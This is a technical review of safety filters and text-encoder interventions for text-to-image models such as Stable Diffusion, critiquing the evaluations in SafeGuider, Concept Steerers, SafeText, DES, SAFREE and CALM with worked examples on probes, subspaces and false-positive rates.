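t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances from a point i to the other points into probabilities proportional to exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²), and then arranges points on a plane to reproduce them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the gaps in such a plot can't be trusted. Adding a constant C to all the squared distances multiplies every term for point i by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels when the terms are divided by their sum. So data with squared distances of 1 within clusters and 2 between them can produce exactly the same plot as data with 101 and 102, where the clusters barely stand apart.

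This change preserves the order of neighbours, so a clean t-SNE plot can still show that prompts really do tend to lie nearest to others from their own collection. But the plot doesn't show why. *InfoClus* (2025) points out that the distances behind t-SNE and UMAP combine all features with equal weight. Collections of harmless recipes and harmless weather reports would probably form separate clusters too.

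Only the PCA plots can directly show linear separability. PCA is a linear projection, so if a straight line divides two groups in the plot, a hyperplane divides them in the original 768 dimensions. This doesn't hold for t-SNE or UMAP, which are nonlinear. Qi and colleagues describe dense regions in the PCA plots but don't report how many prompts a line would misclassify.

### The classifier and its training data

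The classifier was fitted to about 80% of 19,860 embeddings, and Qi and colleagues kept the rest for testing. The full set contains 9,275 Conceptual Captions, 8,585 prompts from META and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. The network has three layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and outputs a probability p that the prompt is safe. Training minimises

L = −mean log p (benign) − mean log(1 − p) (unsafe).

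Averaging within each class gives the two classes equal weight even though they differ in size.

This network can learn curved boundaries, so its success doesn't establish that the classes are linearly separable. For example, if benign prompts lay between two unsafe clusters on a line, the network could separate them but a single threshold on that line couldn't. Qi and colleagues report no linear baseline. Logistic regression on the same embeddings would have been an easy and informative comparison. The training set has almost 15,900 examples, about ten times Cover's capacity for a hyperplane in this space, so chance couldn't explain a near-perfect linear split.

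The labels are a separate problem, because Qi and colleagues use META's prompts as examples of attacks that disguise harmful requests. The prompts come from *ART* (2024), a study of how ordinary users can get unsafe images by accident. Its researchers searched Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and images, for 81 keywords in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They removed any prompt that at least one of three text detectors flagged. They kept the remaining prompts whose images at least one of three image detectors flagged, and called these "safe" prompts with unsafe images.

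The benign captions are labeled by their source and didn't go through this procedure, which labels META prompts based on their generated images. Some of the captions might have failed it. In a later experiment in *ART*, six image detectors checked five generated images for each of 248 COCO captions that had passed the text detectors. They flagged at least one image for 16 of the captions (6.5%), which the researchers attribute mainly to oversensitive detectors.

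### Detection results

Qi and colleagues tested the classifier on held-out prompts from its training collections and on four collections it wasn't trained on. One of these, I2P, contains user prompts on the same seven themes as META. The other three, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, contain adversarial prompts.

| Test prompts | Collection used in training | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
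| META, sexual | yes | 2.05% |
| META, other themes | yes | 1.34% |
| MMA-Diffusion | yes | 1.12% |
| I2P, sexual | no | 5.48% |
| I2P, other themes | no | 1.40% |
| SneakyPrompt | no | 2.78% |
| P4D | no | 0.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | no | 0.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell, other themes | no | 0.01% |

The Ring-A-Bell figure probably stands for zero, since a single miss in a set of a few hundred prompts would already exceed 0.01%.

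Existing text filters did much worse than SafeGuider on META's sexual prompts. An open-source NSFW text classifier missed 37.88% of them and OpenAI's moderation service missed 96.87%. But META excludes prompts that three text detectors had flagged, so it is an unusually hard test for filters of that kind. SafeGuider also had the advantage of being trained on prompts from the same collection.

The false-positive rate was 0.70% on Conceptual Captions and 0.15% (three captions) on the 2,000 COCO captions. The Conceptual Captions results are labeled "9k", but a 20% held-out share would be only about 1,855 captions, so the 0.70% may have been measured partly on training captions.

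Qi and colleagues also claim that the patterns they found hold for other text encoders, but they give no attention or MMD values for those encoders. They do report detection results with two other generators. The miss rate on I2P's sexual prompts was 5.37% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% with Flux.1, which uses both CLIP and a T5 text encoder. They had to retrain the classifier for T5.

### Unsafe content or the style of a prompt gallery

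One unsafe prompt in Qi and colleagues' paper ends with "digital illustration", an artist's name and "on artstation", which refers to a website where artists post their work. People add such phrases to steer an image generator towards a style. Typical captions don't need them, and the paper's plainest benign example, "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park", has none.

A classifier could thus do very well by learning to recognise captions and flagging everything else. It would pass Conceptual Captions and COCO, flag Lexica prompts because of their style, and flag jumbled adversarial prompts because they don't read like descriptions. The results fit this pattern. Length probably isn't the main clue, though, because COCO captions and Lexica prompts can be similarly long. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives about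 12 to 15 words for COCO captions and an average of 17 tokens for one set of Lexica prompts.

The tests on unseen collections do little to rule this out. I2P also comes from Lexica, where Schramowski collected up to 250 prompts for each of 26 keywords, and META uses the same method with more keywords. The two may share some prompts. Adversarial collections can also come from Lexica indirectly. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) built its Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt test sets from I2P's sexual prompts. If Qi and colleagues' versions were built similarly, several of the "out-of-domain" sets are closer to the training data than the name suggests.

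The results with Stable Diffusion 2.1 also suggest that the classifier may partly respond to gallery style. Without SafeGuider, a nudity detector found explicit content in the images for 60.26% of I2P's sexual prompts. SafeGuider caught 94.63% of the same prompts. If that figure counts flagged prompts, as it does in the main experiment, SafeGuider flagged at least 34% of the set even though those prompts produced no detected nudity. Those flags could still be correct, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on filtered images and may fail to draw the explicit content a user asked for.

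None of this shows that the classifier ignores content. The network may well use both content and style, and the benign captions include a few with sensitive words, such as bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and medical training for gunshot wounds. The trouble is that content and source almost always change together in the data:

| | Caption style | Gallery style |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | false-positive rates of 0.15% and 0.70% | not tested |
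| Unsafe | not tested | 1.34% to 5.48% missed |

Harmless prompts from Lexica, such as one for a castle at sunset in the style of some artist, would fill one gap in the evaluation. They matter most in practice because people who use image generators write prompts rather than photo captions. A filter with a 20% false-positive rate on these prompts would be unusable, however well it handled COCO. Plainly worded captions of explicit photos would fill the other gap by showing whether the classifier still recognises sexual content without the usual style words.

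All the benign prompts in this training set come from Conceptual Captions, so a leave-one-dataset-out test isn't possible on the benign side. The filter would also need a separate test on safety-adjacent benign prompts, like the one *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports for its own detector.

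## Does the image generator use the direction? Interventions on the text encoder

SafeGuider's classifier uses the end-of-text embedding, but we can't tell from its error rates whether Stable Diffusion relies on the same information to generate images. Researchers test this by changing the text encoder's vectors and seeing how the images change. Fairly simple changes remove most nudity, which is good evidence that the generator uses these vectors much as the additive model suggests, though the main experiments didn't test the direction of a linear probe itself.

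### Reading a direction and changing it

The direction w that a probe finds may have no effect on the generated image, or it may affect something other than unsafe content. For instance, if the probe has learned to detect the style of a prompt gallery, subtracting w might turn a digital painting into a snapshot without removing the nudity.

The most direct test removes the component along w from each embedding:

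x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

Every prompt then gets the same score b, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Even if nudity disappears from the pictures, the generator may not have been using w, because a large enough change to an embedding can ruin any picture. The experiment therefore also needs to test harmless prompts and, for comparison, random changes of the same size.

A negative result can also mislead, because the best direction for reading a concept isn't always the best one for changing it. In the earlier two-axis example, discriminant analysis gives a w proportional to (0.01, 1), which almost ignores the noisy first axis. If the generator drew nudity according to that first axis, removing the component along w would have almost no effect, while subtracting the difference of means, (1, 1), would work. It therefore makes sense to try both directions.

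### Subtracting nudity with a sparse autoencoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, edited the embeddings with the help of a k-sparse autoencoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that uses at most k features per vector. For each row x of the encoder's table, it computes

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc ) ),

where TopK keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs the row as

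x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the autoencoder had 3,072 features and k was 32. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. Because some features tend to stop activating permanently during training, a second, smaller loss term trains 256 of the least active ones to reconstruct the error left by the others.

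Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the network once, without labels, on vectors from the tenth of the encoder's 12 layers. They used the 4,703 user prompts in I2P, which SafeGuider's evaluation also used. At 77 vectors per prompt, that gives about 362,000 vectors, which is a small training set for an autoencoder. Training for 10,000 steps with batches of 4,096 goes through the set more than 100 times.

Nobody had to look for a "nudity feature" among the 3,072. Kim and Ghadiyaram wrote a concept prompt, a list of nine terms for nudity, and took whichever features it activated. If x_C is the embedding of this list and ENC the encoder half of the autoencoder, the edited embedding is

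x_steered = x + W_dec( λ · ENC(x_C) ).

A positive λ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. The researchers set λ to −0.5 for I2P and to −0.7 for adversarial prompts and for violence, where the concept prompt was just "violence, blood". They switched TopK off during steering because it discarded information they considered critical for both removal and image quality. The edit can therefore involve far more than the 32 features TopK would keep, which makes it harder to believe that the method isolates a few clean concepts.

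Because λ is a scalar, the edit equals λv, where v = W_dec ENC(x_C) depends only on the concept prompt. The edit therefore shifts every user's prompt by the same vector. This makes the experiment a good test of the additive model, in which nudity adds roughly the same vector to a prompt whatever else the prompt describes.

The table shows the share of images in which NudeNet, an automatic detector, found nudity. All the collections except I2P contain adversarial prompts, and the autoencoder was not trained on any of them.

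| Prompts | Number of prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With the nudity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 17.8% | 0.36% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 285 | 88.1% | 7.02% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 95.7% | 6.00% |
| P4D | 151 | 98.7% | 1.99% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 69.7% | 2.11% |

The effect also grows with the magnitude of λ. On I2P, the rate was 2.59% at λ = −0.1, 0.87% at −0.3 and 0.36% at −0.5, so even a small step along v removes most of the nudity. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Kim and Ghadiyaram compared layers, autoencoder sizes and values of λ on the same prompts that they had trained on. MACE, which retrains part of the generator, was more effective in their comparison, averaging 1.68% on the four adversarial collections against 4.28% for Concept Steerers.

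Violence was much harder to remove. On 750 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, about 44% of the images still counted as violent after steering. A two-word concept prompt may be too crude, or violence may not have a single vector that covers both a battlefield and a bar fight. Kim and Ghadiyaram also applied the method to the newer generators SDXL-Turbo and FLUX, but they show only example images for those and don't report rates.

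At the layer where the edit takes place, the fixed shift changes every probe score by the same amount, λ w·v, so the AUROC does not change. A new probe fitted to the steered vectors would separate safe prompts from unsafe ones as well as before, even though Stable Diffusion had almost stopped drawing nudity for the unsafe ones.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried subtracting the concept prompt's raw embedding, without the autoencoder. In their example images, this either left nudity in place or damaged the picture. They conclude that a linear approximation can't replace their method, but their successful edit is also a constant shift, and the nonlinear network only computes it. A raw embedding also contains the mean vector that all prompts share, so subtracting half of the embedding removes much more than nudity. A fairer linear test would subtract the difference between the mean embeddings of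 nude and ordinary prompts, which they don't report testing.

### What the shift does to harmless images

The shift also applies to harmless prompts, so it could make ordinary images worse. To check, Kim and Ghadiyaram generated 10,000 images from COCO captions and computed two standard scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photos, rose from 16.71 to 18.67. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 31.3 to 30.8. Both scores got slightly worse. By comparison, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting had an FID of 28.75.

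In a user study, 22 people compared steered and unsteered versions of 50 safe images. They preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time, the unsteered version 44.9% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. The instructions asked only about visual quality, so participants could have chosen a sharp image even if its content was wrong.

These results are the best reason to think the shift is specific to nudity. If it damaged images in general, results on COCO would have worsened too. However, COCO captions are mostly about things like sheep and kites, and the damage should fall on prompts closer to nudity. A harmless prompt contains no nudity vector, so subtracting one pushes it past neutral. This could distort images of a swimmer, a nursing mother or a classical statue while barely changing an average over COCO. Removing a whole subspace instead of a single vector would put even more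 harmless prompts at risk.

### Direction and magnitude

In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) tested whether the harmfulness of an image depends more on the direction of a prompt's embedding or on its length. They either rotated the embedding without changing its length or lengthened it without changing its direction, with the same limit on the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖. For example, a change of 20 to a vector of length 20 could be a rotation by 60° or a doubling in length.

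The experiment used 1,000 model-written captions for pornographic images and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected before and after each intervention. With a limit of 20, rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of these detections, and lengthening them removed 35.7%. Direction therefore matters much more than length for nudity. This is reassuring for filters that rescale embeddings to length 1 before classifying them, because they discard only the length.

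It doesn't follow that nudity has its own direction. Hu and colleagues don't specify a direction to rotate towards, and a large rotation away from the original would presumably remove a bicycle from a picture too. Both edits also changed the images a lot on COCO captions, so some of the 99.3% may come from pictures that have little to do with their prompts. Concept Steerers is better evidence on this point because its edit left most harmless images nearly intact.

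### Encoders retrained to move unsafe prompts

Retraining the text encoder is a more drastic intervention. The generator stays the same, but unsafe prompts now reach it as different vectors.

An early example is *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a dataset of 165,000 COCO captions and images, each with an unsafe counterpart made by a language model or an image generator. Two of its loss terms pull the embeddings of unsafe items towards the original CLIP embeddings of their harmless counterparts. Two others keep the embeddings of harmless items where they were.

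With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the probability of an inappropriate image fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on test prompts from the new dataset, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. One likely reason is distribution shift, since I2P's prompts come from real users. Another is that many I2P prompts don't look unsafe, and an encoder that has learned to redirect unsafe wording can't do much when the wording is innocent. GPT-3.5 classified 13.9% of I2P prompts as NSFW, compared with 79.1% of the unsafe captions in the new dataset. SafeText's researchers ran into the same problem when they used GPT-4o to keep only the unsafe prompts in I2P and were left with 229.

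The main proposal in SafeText is also a retrained encoder. Its training minimises

mean ‖new(p) − old(p)‖ over safe prompts + 0.2 × mean |cos(new(q), old(q))| over unsafe prompts,

where old and new stand for the encoder before and after. The second term is smallest when each unsafe embedding is perpendicular to its former self. Hu and colleagues trained on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts and images. The new encoder removed at least 98.4% of exposed body parts in every test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including those with adversarial prompts. They had left out prompts that Civitai rated as mildly unsafe, however, so the training set contains few examples from the difficult middle ground.

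Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, introduced Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which chooses a destination for each unsafe prompt. From a set of safe embeddings, it picks the one least similar to the unsafe embedding by cosine; call it s. The target is

t = s − β n/‖n‖,

where n is the embedding of "nudity" and β a constant. Subtracting n is useful because even these safest of safe embeddings had a positive cosine with it. One loss term moves unsafe prompts towards their targets and another holds safe prompts in place. A third makes "nudity" itself resemble the embedding of an empty prompt. Training on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts took 90 seconds.

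Ahn and Jung compared several encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table includes AdvUnlearn, an earlier method that retrains the encoder using the generator's noise estimates and adversarial training.

| Text encoder | Exposed body parts found, I2P | Images with nudity, adversarial prompts | FID on COCO (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 851 | 78.04% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
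| Safe-CLIP | 404 | 37.28% | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27 | 1.44% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 16 | 0.52% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

With DES, 16 body parts remained, 15 of which were feet, bellies and armpits. DES was less effective against one attack that optimised prompts with full access to the retrained model (18.31%). On FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder, it lowered the average rate for adversarial prompts from 56.38% to 8.86%.

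By the two quality scores, DES's images are closer to real photos than the original model's but match their captions less well. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the spread of the embeddings collapses early in DES training and only partly recovers, which may explain this result. The paper argues that the collapse harms the semantic structure of the embedding space, and links well-preserved geometry to better handling of prompts that combine several elements.

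### An old probe on a new encoder

A probe's w and b fit the vectors of one encoder. Retraining the encoder changes the vector for each prompt, so the old hyperplane may no longer separate the prompts correctly.

With DES, the old probe could rank prompts in the wrong order. Ahn and Jung found that the cosine between adversarial prompts and the "nudity" vector was positive with the original encoder and negative with the DES encoder. Suppose a filter uses this cosine as its score, and unsafe prompts score around 0.5 and harmless ones around 0.2. Its AUROC would be close to 1. If retraining moves the unsafe prompts to −0.2 and leaves the harmless ones alone, the AUROC falls to about 0, because the filter now rates harmless prompts as more suspicious than unsafe ones. A change in the overall spread of the embeddings would also make the filter's old threshold unreliable.

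Fitting a new probe might solve the problem, depending on how the encoder was retrained:

- Safe-CLIP tries to give an unsafe caption the same embedding as its harmless counterpart. Where it succeeds, no probe can tell the two apart.
- DES subtracts the same multiple of the "nudity" direction from every target. Unsafe prompts may therefore be just as easy to separate as before, but on the opposite side.
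- SafeText requires each unsafe embedding to be perpendicular to its own old position, which leaves it 767 dimensions to move in. Unsafe prompts might stay together or scatter.

These are predictions from the training objectives, and fitting a linear probe to each retrained encoder would be an easy way to test them. An operator who wants both protections can keep a copy of the original encoder just for the filter. This requires a second pass through a text encoder, which takes little compute compared with generating an image.

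### Layers and positions

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to investigate where in the text encoder the generator's information comes from, in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They generated an image normally, then generated it again with noise added to the word embedding of the caption's subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that the image no longer matched the caption. Next they repeated the noisy run but copied back the clean activations from the normal run for a single layer at a single token. If the image matched the caption again, as measured by CLIP score, they counted that layer and token as a causal state.

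They found only one such state in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, at the last token of the subject in the first self-attention layer. It was the same for objects, styles, colours and actions. Editing experiments supported this: changing one weight matrix in that layer was enough to remove an artistic style or an object, but the same kind of edit in the 11 later self-attention layers had no useful effect.

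This seems at first to conflict with Concept Steerers, which worked best at layer 10. For violence, steering at layers 10 and 12 left about 44% of the images violent, compared with 82% to 85% at layers 4, 6 and 8. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest that later layers represent more abstract concepts, and cite similar observations in *Diffusion Lens* (Toker et al., 2024).

The two results may not conflict, because the experiments changed different numbers of positions. Basu and colleagues repaired one token at a time. By the later layers, other positions have already taken in noise from the subject, so repairing the subject alone doesn't help them, whereas an early repair gets passed on to all of them. Kim and Ghadiyaram shifted every position at once, so their change could still work in a late layer. This doesn't explain why the other half of the first layer, the small network after the attention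 heads, wasn't also a causal state.

Basu and colleagues also didn't test unsafe content, and their result may not carry over to newer generators. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing fails to find any localised knowledge in SD-XL and DeepFloyd.

Still, early mixing of this kind would mean that the end-of-text embedding is not a bottleneck, because information about the subject would also reach the generator through the subject's own row and the padding rows.

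Concept Steerers edits the whole table, so it can't show which rows matter. As written, its formula adds row 5 of the concept prompt to row 5 of the user's prompt, and so on, regardless of which words are in those positions. The list of nudity terms is only about 20 tokens long, so more than 50 of the 77 rows in its table are padding. The shift may work mostly through the padding rows, or the nudity features may be much the same at every position.

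Applying the same shift to only some of the rows would show which explanation is right. Separate runs could edit only the end-of-text row, only the word rows and only the padding rows. If editing the end-of-text row removed the nudity, the generator would depend on the same vector that an end-of-text probe classifies. If the images stayed explicit, a prompt with a harmless-looking end-of-text embedding might still produce an unsafe image through the other 76 rows.

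## CALM: testing whether unsafe content shares one direction or subspace

Concept Steerers removed most nudity by shifting every prompt along the same direction. A general safeguard also has to cover hate symbols, drug deals and open wounds, which may each differ from ordinary prompts in a different way. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) looked for a direction or subspace shared by unsafe content in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. No small set of directions covered all the kinds of unsafe content tested, and removing a larger set damaged harmless terms from related subjects such as boxing and surgery. A linear classifier still caught 94.5% of new unsafe terms, but it also flagged 27% of the harmless terms from those subjects.

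### Removing a subspace from a prompt

Some safeguards start from a list of forbidden terms and remove whatever part of a prompt's embedding resembles the list. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, put the embeddings of the listed terms in the columns of a matrix C. All the weighted sums of these columns form the "toxic subspace". The matrix

P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

projects a vector x onto that subspace, so Px is the part of x inside it and (I − P)x is what remains after removal. For example, if the terms span the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, (2, 1, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5).

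SAFREE edits only the embeddings of suspicious tokens. To find them, it leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the rest and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token gives a distance more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens, SAFREE removes the toxic part of that token's embedding. It then projects the result onto the span of the prompt's averages to keep it close to the generator's usual inputs. SAFREE also sets how many denoising steps use the edited prompt, and it weakens some features of the image as it forms.

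With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 3.4% on I2P, from 98.7% to 38.4% on P4D, and from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. The constant shift in Concept Steerers did much better on P4D and MMA-Diffusion. One reason may be that a shift can push the unsafe component below zero, while a projection only reduces it to zero.

SAFREE can remove only the directions that its listed terms span, so it works well only if those directions also represent unsafe words that aren't on the list. Park and colleagues tested whether they do.

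### The terms and the controls

CALM used the seven categories of the I2P prompt collection: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. ChatGPT wrote 30 words or short phrases for each category, such as "vandalism" and "naked", for a total of 210 unsafe terms. CALM represented each term by its end-of-text embedding from the frozen encoder.

The controls also have 30 terms per category. Six general categories (nature, animals, objects, food, people and activities) are unrelated to unsafe content. Five safety-adjacent ones cover combat sports, historical conflict, action entertainment, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery, with terms such as "sparring", "siege" and "first aid". For a set of categories that clearly belong together, Park and colleagues sorted dog breed names into the groups that kennel clubs use.

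### Angles between subspaces

For each set of terms, they computed the k perpendicular directions that capture as much of the embeddings' squared length as possible, and collected them in a matrix U. To compare U with the matrix V of another set, they used principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. In a formula,

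θⱼ = arccos σⱼ(UᵀV),

where σⱼ is the j-th singular value, and the comparison uses the mean of the k angles. A floor and a wall, for instance, share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and the mean is 45°.

Park and colleagues also report the overlap, which is the mean of cos²θⱼ. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0.5 for the floor and the wall, and k/768 on average for two random subspaces in this encoder.

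| Overlap between subspaces | Unsafe | General benign | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, two samples of 5 terms | 0.342 | 0.372 | |
| Same category, two samples of 10 terms | 0.563 | 0.618 | |
| Same category, two samples of 20 terms | 0.646 | 0.728 | |
| Different categories | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.076 |

In the top row, two lists of five terms for the same category give subspaces about 54° apart, if all the angles are equal. The choice of terms therefore matters a lot. It matters slightly less for benign categories, so the unsafe ones are not unusually stable. The figures for 20 terms must contain a mistake, because Park and colleagues say the two samples have no terms in common, which would require 40 terms from a category that has only 30. If the samples shared at least ten terms, the true overlap between the subspaces is lower than reported.

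The bottom row shows that different unsafe categories, such as hate and self-harm, overlap hardly more than unrelated benign ones, such as food and furniture, and much less than groups of dog breeds. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.01, averaged over the same ranks (4 to 12).

However, this test can't detect the kind of shared direction that a linear probe would use. Park and colleagues subtracted each category's mean before fitting its subspace, because they wanted to study the variation within the category. Suppose every unsafe term differed from a comparable benign term by the same vector h. Subtracting each category's mean would remove h, and the remaining subspaces could be perpendicular even though h separates all unsafe terms from all benign ones. The bottom row therefore rules out shared variation around the means, but the means could still all be shifted in the same direction.

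### Covering a category left out

The next test imitates a safeguard that meets a kind of content its list didn't include. It relies on coverage, the average share of a term's squared length that lies inside a subspace:

Cov = mean of ‖Uᵀx‖² / ‖x‖².

If the subspace is the first axis, the vector (3, 4) has a coverage of 9/25, or 0.36. Park and colleagues fitted a subspace to six unsafe categories and computed the held-out transfer ratio,

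HTR = Cov(category left out) / Cov(the six categories).

If coverage were 0.4 for the left-out category and 0.8 for the other six, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace covers the left-out category about as well as the others. In the experiment, coverage of the left-out category stayed far below that of the other six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap.

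Some of this gap would appear even if the categories made no difference, because the denominator is measured on the same terms that determined the subspace. For example, 180 random vectors in 768 dimensions span a subspace that covers them completely but covers a new random vector by only about 180/768, giving a ratio of 0.23. A fairer denominator would use new terms from the six old categories. It would also help to know how well the subspace covers a benign category such as food, which Park and colleagues don't report. The result still matters for SAFREE because an operator cares whether the list covers unlisted words, not why it fails to.

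### How many directions unsafe terms need

If a small subspace covers too little, an operator could remove a bigger one. The size needed depends on how the terms spread out, which Park and colleagues measured with the effective rank. Let σⱼ be the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, and let pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σσ² be the share of the total squared length along direction j. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ ).

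Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is only 1.38, because most of the total lies along one direction.

The effective rank was about 22 for a single unsafe category and 187.47 for all seven together. These numbers partly reflect how many terms there were. After subtracting the mean, the 30 terms in one category can span at most 29 directions and all 210 terms at most 209, and any varied list would come fairly close to those limits. Park and colleagues give no effective rank for the benign categories, so we can't tell from these figures whether unsafe content is more varied than food.

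The two figures also can't both follow the formula. The effective rank of the combined set can't exceed the sum of the seven categories' effective ranks, about 22 each, plus at most 6 for the differences between their means, or about 160 in total. The pooled figure may come from plain singular values rather than their squares, which would give a higher number. The general conclusion probably still holds, since deleting even 100 directions from every prompt would remove a large part of the space.

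### Damage to nearby benign terms

Park and colleagues then removed a pooled unsafe subspace from the embeddings of all the terms, rescaled the results to length 1 and measured how much had changed. One measure was the cosine between the old and new vectors, which equals √(1 − coverage). For example, removing the first axis from (3, 4), where coverage is 0.36, leaves (0, 4), and the cosine is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The more of a term this kind of safeguard covers, the more it changes the term, so its usefulness depends on whether it covers benign terms much less than unsafe ones.

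The other measure was the share of a term's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary that stayed among its nearest ten, weighted by their cosine similarity to the term. For example, if a term had three neighbours with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, losing the middle one would give a score of 1.6/2.4, or 0.67.

By both measures, unsafe terms changed most, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general benign terms. Removing more directions damaged the safety-adjacent terms further and eventually affected the general terms too. Park and colleagues call this a trade-off between coverage and selectivity, because a larger subspace captures more unsafe content but also distorts more harmless content.

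Repeating the analysis with a T5 text encoder and with OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, a larger encoder that SDXL uses, gave similar trends, although T5 embeddings changed more overall. The trade-off is therefore not specific to one CLIP model or to encoders trained on images, since T5 was trained only on text.

The test is harsher than SAFREE, which leaves most tokens in a prompt unchanged. But SAFREE picks tokens by comparing them with the rest of the same prompt, so it could easily pick "surgery" in a harmless request for a picture of an operating theatre.

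### A linear classifier on the same terms

The result that matters most for prompt filters takes up only a few lines of the paper. Park and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to distinguish unsafe terms from general benign ones and tested it on three groups. It flagged

- 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out from fitting,
- 3.4% of the general benign terms,
- 27.0% of the safety-adjacent benign terms.

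The two classes contained only 390 terms, few enough for a hyperplane to separate them under any labels by Cover's counting argument, so the classifier should be judged by its held-out rates. These show that unsafe terms as a group are easy to distinguish from words like "river" and "sandwich". But the false-positive rate was eight times as high on safety-adjacent terms, which suggests that the classifier partly detects subjects such as weapons, injuries and fighting, whether or not the content is allowed.

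This is understandable, since nothing in the training data marked those subjects as harmless. Including many safety-adjacent terms among the benign training examples would probably lower the 27.0%, but might also increase the number of unsafe terms missed. Park and colleagues don't report such a test, so their figure is a reason to choose benign data carefully but doesn't establish a limit on what a hyperplane can do.

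The word lists also have flaws. "Bleeding" is listed as unsafe under self-harm and allowed under medical emergencies, so no classifier could get both right. At least seven terms, including "doctor", "nurse" and "athlete", are in both the general and the safety-adjacent lists. If the classifier was trained on them as benign examples, this overlap biases the result in the other direction, making the 27.0% slightly too low. Neither problem affects enough terms to explain the gap between 3.4% and 27.0%.

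### What the error rates would mean in use

At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 prompts are again unsafe, the filter catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags 337 of the 9,900 benign prompts, so only 22% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct while it catches as many unsafe prompts, its false-positive rate would have to be below 1%.

That calculation assumes that no benign prompt is about a nearby subject. If a tenth of them are, the numbers become:

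| Type of prompt | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 94.5% | 95 |
| Safety-adjacent benign | 990 | 27.0% | 267 |
| Other benign | 8,910 | 3.4% | 303 |

Now only 14% of the flags are correct, and safety-adjacent prompts account for nearly half of the false alarms. Those affected would mostly be the same people each time, such as medical illustrators, history teachers and martial arts fans. An average over all users would hide how often the filter blocks them.

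However, the rates come from single words and short phrases, and full prompts could give better or worse results. "Punch" is ambiguous on its own, but a whole sentence may make clear that the scene is a boxing class. On the other hand, the style words and background details in a long prompt can obscure one unsafe phrase. The example shows how much safety-adjacent prompts can matter, but an operator would need to measure the rates on real prompts.

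### A separating plane without a shared subspace

It may seem odd that a single hyperplane detects unsafe terms so well when the categories have so little in common. A toy example shows how this can happen. Put benign terms at the origin of a seven-dimensional space, and put the terms of each unsafe category one unit along an axis of their own. The categories are then perpendicular to each other and share nothing. But the score

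s(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇ − 0.5

is −0.5 for every benign term and +0.5 for every unsafe one. The probe collects seven separate signals into one sum.

Removing the direction that this probe uses, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), from every vector leaves a term on the nudity axis with 6/7 of its value there. If the generator draws nudity according to that axis, the picture will hardly change. The embedding still contains the unsafe content, but no linear probe can separate the classes any more, because the benign point is now the average of the seven unsafe points.

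High effective rank and perpendicular categories make it harder to remove unsafe content by deleting a small subspace, because the deletion has to cover every direction that the generator uses for unsafe content while leaving harmless content alone. They are not evidence against a linear filter, which needs only one direction along which the classes differ, even if that direction accounts for a tiny part of each embedding.

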